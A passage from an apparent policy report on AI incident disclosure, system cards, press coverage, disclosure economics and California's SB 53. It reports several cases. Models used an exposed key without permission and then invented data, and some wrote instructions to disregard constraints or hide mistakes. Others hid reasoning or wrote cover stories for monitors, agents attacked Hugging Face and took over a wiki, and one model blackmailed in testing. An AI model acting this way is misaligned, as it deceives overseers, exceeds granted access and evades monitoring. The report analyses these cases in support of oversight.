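| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may require OpenAI to notify others or review safety more broadly | None |

These targets are a clear improvement on waiting for the next model, and OpenAI says it will publish even when it can't yet fully explain the behaviour. But the incidents that matter most to outsiders may take the longest to appear. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the track without a deadline (*OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, The Korea Times, 2026). The wiki incident might have gone there too, because it also involved a third party.

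OpenAI published six reports with the framework. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) notes that all six concerned unreleased research models or training runs, which a card for a released product could easily have missed. In one case, a model looking for company earnings found an exposed access key and used it without permission. When it still could not find the figures, it invented them. In another, a model in the Astra family wrote unauthorised instructions into summaries of its own work, including some to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

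One report described how GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, had added instructions to hide mistakes and make up missing data. The report came out after the model's system card, so people who relied on the card when it was released could not have taken the report into account.

The reports don't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI warned that they describe individual cases and are neither a complete set nor representative of the most severe incidents. The 27 summaries don't give a rate without a total to compare them with. OpenAI also decides which incidents to publish, so when no report appears, outsiders can't tell whether there was no incident, nobody flagged one or the company kept one private.

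In Europe, developers must report some serious incidents to the authorities, but those reports are not public. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Until then, its framework has much the same weakness as a system card, because the company chooses what to disclose.

### Three dismissals

The Wall Street Journal was also first to report that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed to AFP that it had parted with three people for mishandling sensitive information, but did not confirm their names. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, OpenAI accused them of passing material to an outside safety organisation, but the initial reports did not identify the material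 or the organisation.

The researchers then gave their account under their own names. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which their staff spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he said OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him in his exit call of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, and the three researchers wrote in a letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

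OpenAI repeated on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers and preserving people's ability to monitor models. OpenAI did not say which information the researchers had mishandled.

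The two sides' accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job is to help outside investigators could share more than company policy allows, and a company could enforce that policy more strictly against people whose views it dislikes. To decide between these explanations, an outsider would need to see the messages and know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. A newspaper could confirm the dismissals but not either side's account of the motive.

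OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when The Information reported that the company had dismissed two researchers for alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. The three researchers warned that the 2026 dismissals, whether or not they were justified, had made former colleagues more reluctant to speak. This could affect outside evaluators as well as reporters, because both depend on employees being willing to answer questions.

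### Staff who think models are too dangerous to release

On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates. They said many employees at the companies no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Researchers had found these models difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

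According to Mills, staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees said their executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit first.

Neither company's published reply denied that staff held these views. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a sensible objection to internal-only use, and it is also a reason for outsiders to want information about models that never reach customers.

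Some of the story fits what the companies had already published. OpenAI's September card, for example, had described Astra's reasoning as harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and the company's incident reports had disclosed misbehaviour by unreleased models. But Mills named no models and gave no test results to support the claim that some were impossible to control, so readers could not tell how the researchers had tried to control them.

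The story is good evidence of serious disagreement, but it doesn't reliably show how many employees at the two large companies share the concern. Although the number of sources is impressive for a news story, some were outside the companies, and people who are worried have more reason to contact a reporter than people who aren't. An anonymous staff survey with a published response rate would better measure how common the concern is.

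Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that Americans deserved "to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. At a hearing, members of Congress could ask the employees which tests they meant and how they knew the results.

### How far to trust an unnamed source

Readers of a story like Mills's have to trust that the reporter chose credible sources and checked what they said. They can't ask whether a source saw a test or only heard about it from a colleague. The number of sources can also mislead, because if only one of four sources attended a meeting and the other three heard about it from that person, the reporter has only one separate account of it.

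Anonymity is well justified here, since someone who criticises an AI company could lose a job and perhaps valuable shares. Whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures, but a source can't be sure they will cover a conversation with a reporter. If reporters quoted only named sources, the public would hear mostly from executives and former staff.

Retelling can make an anonymous claim look stronger than it was, so readers weighing one may need to check the original story. Reuters attributed the claim that OpenAI had kept the wiki incident quiet to two people "familiar with the matter". Nolan's account for Fortune described them as unnamed OpenAI employees whom executives had pressured to keep quiet. Reuters didn't identify the two as employees or report that executives had pressured them. It cited four people familiar with the matter for the claim about resistance to a wider investigation,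 but didn't identify them as employees either.

Sources also have motives, whether or not reporters name them. A dismissed researcher has a reputation to defend, and an employee who wants slower development has a reason to stress the most alarming results. An executive who calls a model too risky to release may be marketing it, a suspicion the Mythos card also raised. These motives don't make a claim false, but they give readers a reason to prefer claims they can check against other evidence. Readers could check the wiki story without relying on Reuters' unnamed sources, because the posts and edit history were available.

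Leaks and discoveries are too irregular to show which developer has the worst record. Most of the incidents in the table involve OpenAI. It may have had more incidents than its competitors, but it also published a batch of reports, attracted more scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack and had employees who were willing to talk. A developer whose staff say nothing could have just as many incidents with far fewer of them public. Researchers could find the German wiki only because the agents had written on the open internet, and a web search would not have turned up a message board inside OpenAI's own network.

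## Does publicity change what developers do?

Twelve days after Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, OpenAI published rules for disclosing such incidents. It had promised the rules in its response to the story, which suggests that the story had some effect. But members of Congress were already questioning the company about the attack on Hugging Face, and it might have written similar rules that autumn without the Reuters story. Nobody can observe what a company would have done without press coverage, but comparing several episodes gives some idea, because developers have sometimes faced much the same complaints and done nothing.

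### How a bad story could cost a company something

A critical story does a developer little harm unless customers, staff, recruits, investors, lawmakers or rival companies act on it.

The evidence about customers is mostly anecdotal. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Willison complained that Grok's recent antisemitic posts had not helped developers trust it and that the new model had no system card. A year later, the software engineer Addy Osmani wrote that some users would not adopt Grok 4.5 on governance grounds. However, he tied their objection to the company's ownership, which a better system card would not change.

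Customers seem to have more effect when they can see a model misbehave. xAI apologised for the antisemitic posts. Within about a week of launching Grok 4, it had also changed the model's standing instructions to stop similar behaviour and published the changes. OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem. A missing system card doesn't affect customers' conversations with a chatbot, so fewer of them have a reason to complain.

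Staff have more leverage because skilled researchers are hard to replace. The best evidence is from May 2024, when Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees from criticising it. Within about a week, OpenAI had dropped the clause from its standard paperwork and released most of those who had already signed. Altman said the company had been revising the paperwork for about a month, so later leavers might have got better terms anyway. It is less likely that OpenAI would have released the earlier ones without the coverage, because they had agreed not to reveal that the agreement existed and few outsiders knew to ask about it.

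Researchers at other developers have also criticized xAI for not publishing a system card for Grok 4. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reports that Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek customarily publish cards, unlike xAI with Grok 4. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless". Both men worked for competitors, but their criticism also reached the fairly small group of researchers whom all these companies want to hire. It is unknown whether xAI lost any recruits as a result. Competition also discourages such reporting, since a developer that delays a release until its safety report is ready may lose customers to one that doesn't.

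The evidence about investors is thinnest. xAI, now operating as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, its first model since going public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A listed company's share price could fall if investors lost confidence. But a missing system card would be only one of many possible reasons for the price to move on the day of a release, and investors may care much more about how the model compares with its competitors.

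Lawmakers can eventually change the rules, and before they do, a company may find it awkward to ignore their questions. Google's experience in 2025 is the clearest example.

### What developers did after the complaints

| Episode | What critics objected to | Who complained | What the company did | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | A ban on criticism by former staff | Former staff, through Vox | Dropped the ban and released most signatories | About a week |
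| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | No card at release | Reporters and governance experts, then 60 British lawmakers | Published a six-page card, then a longer report | 22 days for the card, about three months for the report |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No card | Writers on AI safety | Declined to publish one | No change |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | No card | Reporters and rivals' researchers | Published a card | Six weeks |
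| Anthropic's safety framework, February 2026 | The end of its pledge to pause | Outside critics | Kept the new policy | No change |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | No card at launch | A watchdog group and the trade press | Published a card that focuses on capabilities | After launch, date unclear |

Google would probably have published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro even if nobody had complained. On 2 April, eight days after the release, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that one was "forthcoming". The next day Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card yet because the release was experimental. The exchange appears in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. The card came out on 16 April, when Google released essentially the same model as a "preview". Late cards were also fairly common,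 and OpenAI had published the one for its Deep Research agent weeks after launch. Criticism may have led Google to publish sooner, but these dates don't establish that.

There is better evidence that criticism changed what Google disclosed. The first version of the card did not mention outside testing. Twelve days later, Google added that third parties had tested the model, but did not name them. It had also not answered Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was among them. PauseAI based its case on that silence, because Google had promised at Seoul to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in assessing its models.

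On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British lawmakers. PauseAI's members had been emailing their representatives to ask them to sign. TIME quoted an accompanying statement in which the former defence secretary Des Browne warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated these commitments as optional. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI and other third parties had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. A reporter had first asked a question that went unanswered, a campaigner then complained, and the parliamentarians' letter followed. Google supplied the missing fact five months after the release.

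The lawmakers had asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name all its outside testers and the dates of their tests. In its reply, as Fortune quoted it, Google named only AISI and mentioned no timetable.

OpenAI declined to publish a system card for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. That is a defensible reading of the 2023 White House commitments if the frontier they mention moves with each release. Critics had little basis for public pressure, because OpenAI had published a report on the stronger o3 the same week and they could not easily argue that the weaker model was the dangerous one.

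### A card gained and then delayed

Pressure is a more plausible cause for Grok 4, because xAI had released earlier versions of Grok without publishing safety tests either. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported a week after the launch that xAI had not told Fortune whether a card existed or would appear. xAI eventually published a card dated 20 August. But it had also promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and it issued a new one at the same time as the card. European Union rules for developers of general-purpose models had begun to apply on 2 August. Pressure, the Seoul promise or the EU rules could have led xAI to publish the card.

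The critics also got less than they wanted. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes two of the framework's limits. The first requires a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The second requires it to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, and xAI did not say whether it had met this limit. According to the post, both limits are nearly meaningless as evidence of safety.

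Still, the Grok 4 card had some lasting value. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published the following April, reuses the earlier card's refusal test, a set of several thousand harmful requests in six languages. A new card takes less work when the company has already built such a test.

In July 2026, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 without a system card or any safety results, according to the trade publication Forkast. The newsletter post *Model Drop* also noted that there was no card at launch. Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* relays an argument by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that the company may have broken California law. This criticism is somewhat unexpected in the Center's newsletter because its director, Dan Hendrycks, had been advising xAI on safety when it released Grok 4.

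SpaceXAI has since posted a card for Grok 4.5. The card's stated "primary purpose" is to detail the model's capabilities. When Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) called it the second release in a row without a card. Either the Grok 4.5 card had not yet been posted, or Forkast missed it or counted only cards available at launch.

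SpaceXAI updated its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which EU law requires, to cover Grok 4.6 on the day it put the new model on the European market. The contrast with its safety reporting suggests that a year of criticism had not made a safety report part of the company's launch routine, although the required training-data summary was. SpaceXAI faced both bad publicity and a possible legal complaint over Grok 4.5, so its later card doesn't show which of them mattered.

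### A pledge that publicity did not save

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped the pledge in the third version of its safety framework and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic published the change itself, so critics could compare the old and new texts that day, but it kept the new policy despite the embarrassment.

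Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had told Transformer in 2025 that companies would probably break their safety policies "at least in spirit" if AI became very risky within a few years, because they would not have time to prepare. Anthropic rewrote its policy before it had to choose between breaking it and stopping work. In November, it told Axios that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. That sounds a little like the old pledge, but it sets no condition under which the company has to stop, so outsiders have no specific commitment to hold it to.

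OpenAI could release its former staff from their agreements without giving up much, and publishing a card takes work that the company may already have done, whereas a developer that paused could lose its place among the leaders. These episodes fit the view that publicity changes what developers do when the remedy requires little sacrifice. But there are only six episodes, and all were prominent enough to attract attention. Developers may also have published many cards on time because they expected criticism if they didn't, and those successes would leave no episode to study.

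### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have a theory of when a seller will voluntarily reveal unflattering facts. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100 each. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may keep quiet but may not lie. If he says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

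Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to report. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes the missing fact is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

The argument implies that an AI developer with decent test results would publish them to avoid being mistaken for one with terrible results. Once the best developers had published, those still silent would look worse on average, so the next best would want to publish too.

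Publishing has a downside, however, and a modest one is enough to interrupt this process. Suppose developers' models have risk scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer wants its model to look as safe as possible. If a developer publishes, the audience learns its model's true score, but alarming headlines make the model look 20 points worse. If it stays silent, the audience assumes its model has the average risk of all silent developers' models.

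Let *t* be the score at which a developer is indifferent between the two. Developers below *t* publish, and those above it stay silent. The silent ones have scores from *t* to 100, with an average of (*t* + 100) / 2. At the dividing line, publishing and silence must look equally bad:

*t* + 20 = (*t* + 100) / 2

which gives *t* = 60. The average score of the silent developers is then 80. A developer with a score of 50 would look like a 70 if it published, which is better than 80, so it publishes. One with a score of 70 would look like a 90, so it keeps quiet.

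With no headline penalty, the same equation gives *t* = 100 and practically everyone publishes. More generally, a headline penalty of *c* points gives *t* = 100 − 2*c* for any *c* up to 50.

| Cost of headlines | Who publishes | Average risk of the silent developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically everyone | Close to 100 |
| 10 | Scores below 80 | 90 |
| 20 | Scores below 60 | 80 |
| 30 | Scores below 40 | 70 |
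| 50 | Nobody | 50 |

As disclosure draws more bad press, a developer's silence becomes weaker evidence that it is dangerous, because more of the silent developers are fairly safe companies avoiding that press. The dangerous ones are then harder to identify.

Real system cards depart from the theory in two ways. Grossman assumed that buyers could verify a statement for free, but outsiders can't repeat many of the tests in a card. A developer may also have no results to hide because it never ran the tests. If outsiders can't distinguish that developer from one with bad results, they can infer less from its silence. Hendrycks defended xAI by announcing that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Under the theory, this made the company's silence look worse. Marks responded much as Milgrom's sceptical buyer would, by wondering which tests xAI had run and whether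 the results called for more safeguards.

Milgrom's condition that buyers can detect withholding also helps explain why critics concentrate on missing cards. Anyone can see that a card is missing, but only a reader who knows what a 300-page card should contain can notice that it omits one result.

### Whether people draw the conclusion

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory. One participant, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or leave the report blank. Another, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more when the guess was high, so a blank report should have made receivers suspect a very low number.

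Senders disclosed good numbers and withheld bad ones, roughly as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of a blank report unless they got repeated feedback, so senders with low numbers gained by withholding them. Senders also predicted receivers' guesses fairly accurately, and those who withheld more acted consistently with those predictions.

In the worked example, an audience that isn't suspicious enough might treat every silent developer as average, with a risk score of 50, without realizing that the silent ones are worse. With a headline penalty of 20, only developers scoring below 30 would then publish. The silent ones would actually average 65, so the audience would underestimate their risk by 15 points.

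A game with numbers from 1 to 5 is very different from a decision about which AI model to buy, and some readers of system cards are specialists who notice gaps. The finding about feedback is still concerning because members of the public seldom learn what a missing card would have said, so they get little practice in interpreting silence. A column on VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". Reporters can help too, as Fortune did with its headline that Musk had released Grok 4 "without any safety reports", an absence readers would probably not have noticed.

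### Should critics go easy on a poor card?

Some people who want outsiders to scrutinise system cards more closely also argue that a company should never face more hostility for publishing a poor card than for publishing none. Otherwise, they worry, critics would mainly hurt the developers that disclose the most, and the others would learn not to disclose.

Press coverage can fall on the developer that looked for a problem, as it did when blackmail by Claude Opus 4 made headlines. Forkast's article on Grok 4.5 offers another example. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 had disclosed that the model claimed to have done work it hadn't and took destructive actions on resources the user had not named, which a reporter could easily turn into a story. SpaceXAI had published nothing at launch that would support an equivalent story about Grok 4.5, but that was no evidence that Grok behaved better.

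In the worked example, critics could correct the imbalance by attaching a penalty to silence as well. If silence costs *s* points, the dividing line becomes

*t* = 100 − 2(*c* − *s*)

If the penalty is 20 points for headlines and 10 for silence, developers with scores up to 80 publish their system cards. If both penalties are 20 points, almost all developers publish. Only the difference between the two penalties affects the decision, so critics can be harsh about a poor card as long as they are at least as harsh about a missing one.

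A reasonable objection is that this would let a company escape criticism by publishing a few pages of favourable results. The example treats disclosure as all or nothing, but a company can publish its coding scores and leave out its tests on biological weapons. Grossman's argument about the apples also covers partial statements. A buyer who hears "at least six" gives the seller credit for only six apples. For a system card, this means giving the company credit for the results it reports and judging each important gap as harshly as a missing card. A company whose card is mainly about capabilities would get little credit on safety.

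If a developer admits in a system card that something went wrong in training, a reporter can also ask its competitors whether the same thing happened to them and publish any refusal to answer. The developer that disclosed the problem is then not the only one under scrutiny, and the silent companies have a reason to explain themselves. This takes more work than writing only about the developer that disclosed it, which may be why it is less common.

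### Will system cards get worse?

The same people also forecast that cards will get worse as AI becomes more powerful, mainly because companies will have stronger reasons to mislead. If the risks grow, a company that wants to call its model safe will have to stretch the evidence further. Governments may also be more willing to restrict a developer that admits to serious danger, so a company that publishes a candid card could lose its lead, which would hurt it much more than brief bad press. Employees read the cards too, and executives might want to avoid alarming them.

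In the worked example, raising the penalty from headlines from 20 to 30 points cuts the share of developers that publish from 60% to 40%. In practice, the drop might be larger for the worst results, which the public most needs, since a developer with a reassuring card has less to fear from a worried government. A company that can withhold bad results also has more reason to take risks, because outsiders will hear mainly about the risks that turned out well.

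The forecast also includes problems that could arise without any intent to deceive. Companies may keep more of their methods secret as competition intensifies, so that the cards increasingly rely on evidence readers can't see. They may test earlier versions of a model instead of the one they release. Staff may leave the writing to AI systems that can produce a plausible card but can't get the argument right. The time between a card's publication and a possible catastrophe may also shrink, leaving outsiders less time to find the card's mistakes.

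Some things could counteract the predicted decline in system card quality. AI could run more experiments and read far more transcripts than people can, companies may put more effort into their cards as more depends on them, and outsiders would have a stronger motive to check them. Decline is still more likely under this forecast, which is based on a judgement about incentives rather than an extrapolation from measured quality.

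The record so far is mixed. Anthropic gave clearer cut-offs in its card for Opus 4.6 than any of the three large developers had in spring 2025, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra could evade monitoring, though it had strong commercial reasons to leave that out. Those disclosures don't fit a general decline in disclosure. But Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, and SpaceXAI published a card for Grok 4.20 in April but launched Grok 4.5 without one in July.

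To detect a decline, it would be better to score each developer's system cards every year against the same list of questions than to measure their length, since AI makes it easy to write more pages. Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score the spring 2025 reports against a common list. A model released without a card would count as zero.

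## When can a missing or false report be punished by law?

In 2025, a developer that launched a model without a system card risked little more than bad publicity. Since January 2026, doing so may also break California law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish certain facts about their models and forbids them from misleading people about the most serious risks. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the act's text.

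The act covers much less than a typical system card, because most of its duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't cover a chatbot reinforcing one user's eating disorder, even if its test results are very poor.

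### Who has to publish, and what

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. It adds duties for "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Document | Who must produce it | Contents | Timing |
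|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, basic part | Every frontier developer | Website, a way to contact the company, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model |
| Transparency report, risk part | Large developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework | The same |
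| Safety framework | Large developers | Ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and internal use of models | Reviewed every year |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from models the company uses itself | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, to a state agency and not the public |

SB 53 defines a frontier model by computing power, so a company can't justify withholding a report on the grounds that it has stronger models. OpenAI gave that reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1. But outsiders often don't know how much computing power a company used, so they may be unable to tell whether the law covers a model. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 2027 and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

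A company can satisfy the law with a system card that contains the required information, or it can publish that information in another form. The missing card for Grok 4.5 didn't prove a violation by itself. The state would have to show that the law covered the model and that SpaceXAI's website lacked the required report at launch. If the report was missing then, posting a card later would not meet the deadline.

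The risk part of the report can also contain very little detail. SB 53 requires summaries but doesn't specify how many tests a company must run, how hard it must try to draw out the model's abilities, or whether it must give human scores for comparison. A few paragraphs might comply with the law but meet hardly any of the STREAM criteria. A company must publish a report only when it makes a model available to others, so OpenAI didn't have to publish one for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved.

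SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the redactions when the company makes them. METR did check the redactions in Anthropic's report on sabotage.

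### When a promise becomes binding

SB 53's biggest change for large developers concerns their safety frameworks. Each company still writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds, but it must then comply with the framework or face a penalty. The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 included no penalty for breaking them.

A company can still weaken its framework under SB 53. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but the act sets no standard for the justification. A company can also separate its legal duties from its other promises, as Anthropic did when it wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy. A pledge that appears only in the older policy may not be enforceable under the act, although a false statement about that pledge could be punished if the statement concerned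 catastrophic risk.

The ban on false statements is broader than the publishing rules because it also covers what developers say outside official documents, such as in an executive's interview. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks.

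An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company rates a model below its threshold for biological weapons, and the model later proves to be above it. If the company tested carefully and believed the results, it would probably be safe from punishment. It would struggle to claim good faith if it had seen a much worse result under better elicitation and kept quiet about it. The exception also shouldn't cover a sincere conclusion that no careful person would have drawn from the tests, because that conclusion wasn't reasonable. The details in a system card could become evidence for either side.

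A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban on false statements, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, not a watchdog group or a misled customer.

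Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about $128,000 a minute, so the company earned the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 roughly every eight minutes. The law doesn't define how to count violations, and a court could find several in one release. Even so, a company of this size would probably fear the lawsuit, and the documents it might have to produce, more than the fine.

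### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

These rules faced an early public test about a month after they took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it rated High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the model.

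The framework required special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk against behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project argued that the model had reached the High level and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had used the card to clarify it. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy and therefore concluded that the model didn't need the safeguards.

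Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, so he knew the law well but was not neutral. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. Otherwise a company can decide what its rule means after it knows how the model scored.

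Even on OpenAI's reading, its case depended on whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this, and it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This casts doubt on OpenAI's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of the level of autonomy at which OpenAI thinks the safeguards are necessary.

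The wording of SB 53 suggests that a prosecutor could consider two separate charges. The first is that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so an honest misreading of the framework would not obviously excuse this failure, though it might reduce the penalty. The second is that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to comply. The exception would apply here, and real ambiguity in the framework would help OpenAI show that its statement was reasonable.

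The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. This leaves the accusation against the company unresolved and gives other developers no guidance on how to read their own frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". In his view, the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. The dispute shows that even this requirement can be hard to enforce when the company's plan is loosely worded.

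### Reports that only the state receives

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office.

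The deadlines are strict, but the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control over a model, but only if somebody is hurt. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the attack on Hugging Face or the takeover of the German wiki, so OpenAI would probably have to report either incident only if it fell into the last category. A company could argue that its agents had broken rules without making a catastrophe materially more likely.

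Reporters can't use California's public records law to get the incident reports, the summaries of risks from internal use, or the reports that employees make under the act. Officials may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Starting in January 2027, the Office has to produce an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year. Readers may learn how many incidents companies reported, but not which company had them. The secrecy could encourage fuller reporting, and some of the details would help attackers, but the public will still depend on journalists and the companies for an account of any particular incident.

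### Which employees the law protects

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. It also forbids contracts and policies that prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report, but doesn't have to be right.

The section protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include many safety researchers but perhaps not an engineer who comes across a problem by chance. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include newspapers or outside evaluators, so the people who spoke to Axios about unreleased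 models could not rely on this section for that conversation. Neither could the OpenAI researchers who believed they had lost their jobs over contact with outside evaluators. Employees whom the new section doesn't cover can still use California's general whistleblower law.

Large developers also have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company has to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

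A covered employee who sues has to show only that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The court can order the company to stop the alleged retaliation while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. Because employees can sue, enforcement of this part of SB 53 doesn't depend on the Attorney General's willingness to act, unlike enforcement of the publishing rules.

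These rights help journalism only indirectly. An employee can prompt an official investigation that a reporter may later learn about, but the law gives the employee a reason to go to the state first.

### New York, Illinois, Europe and Washington

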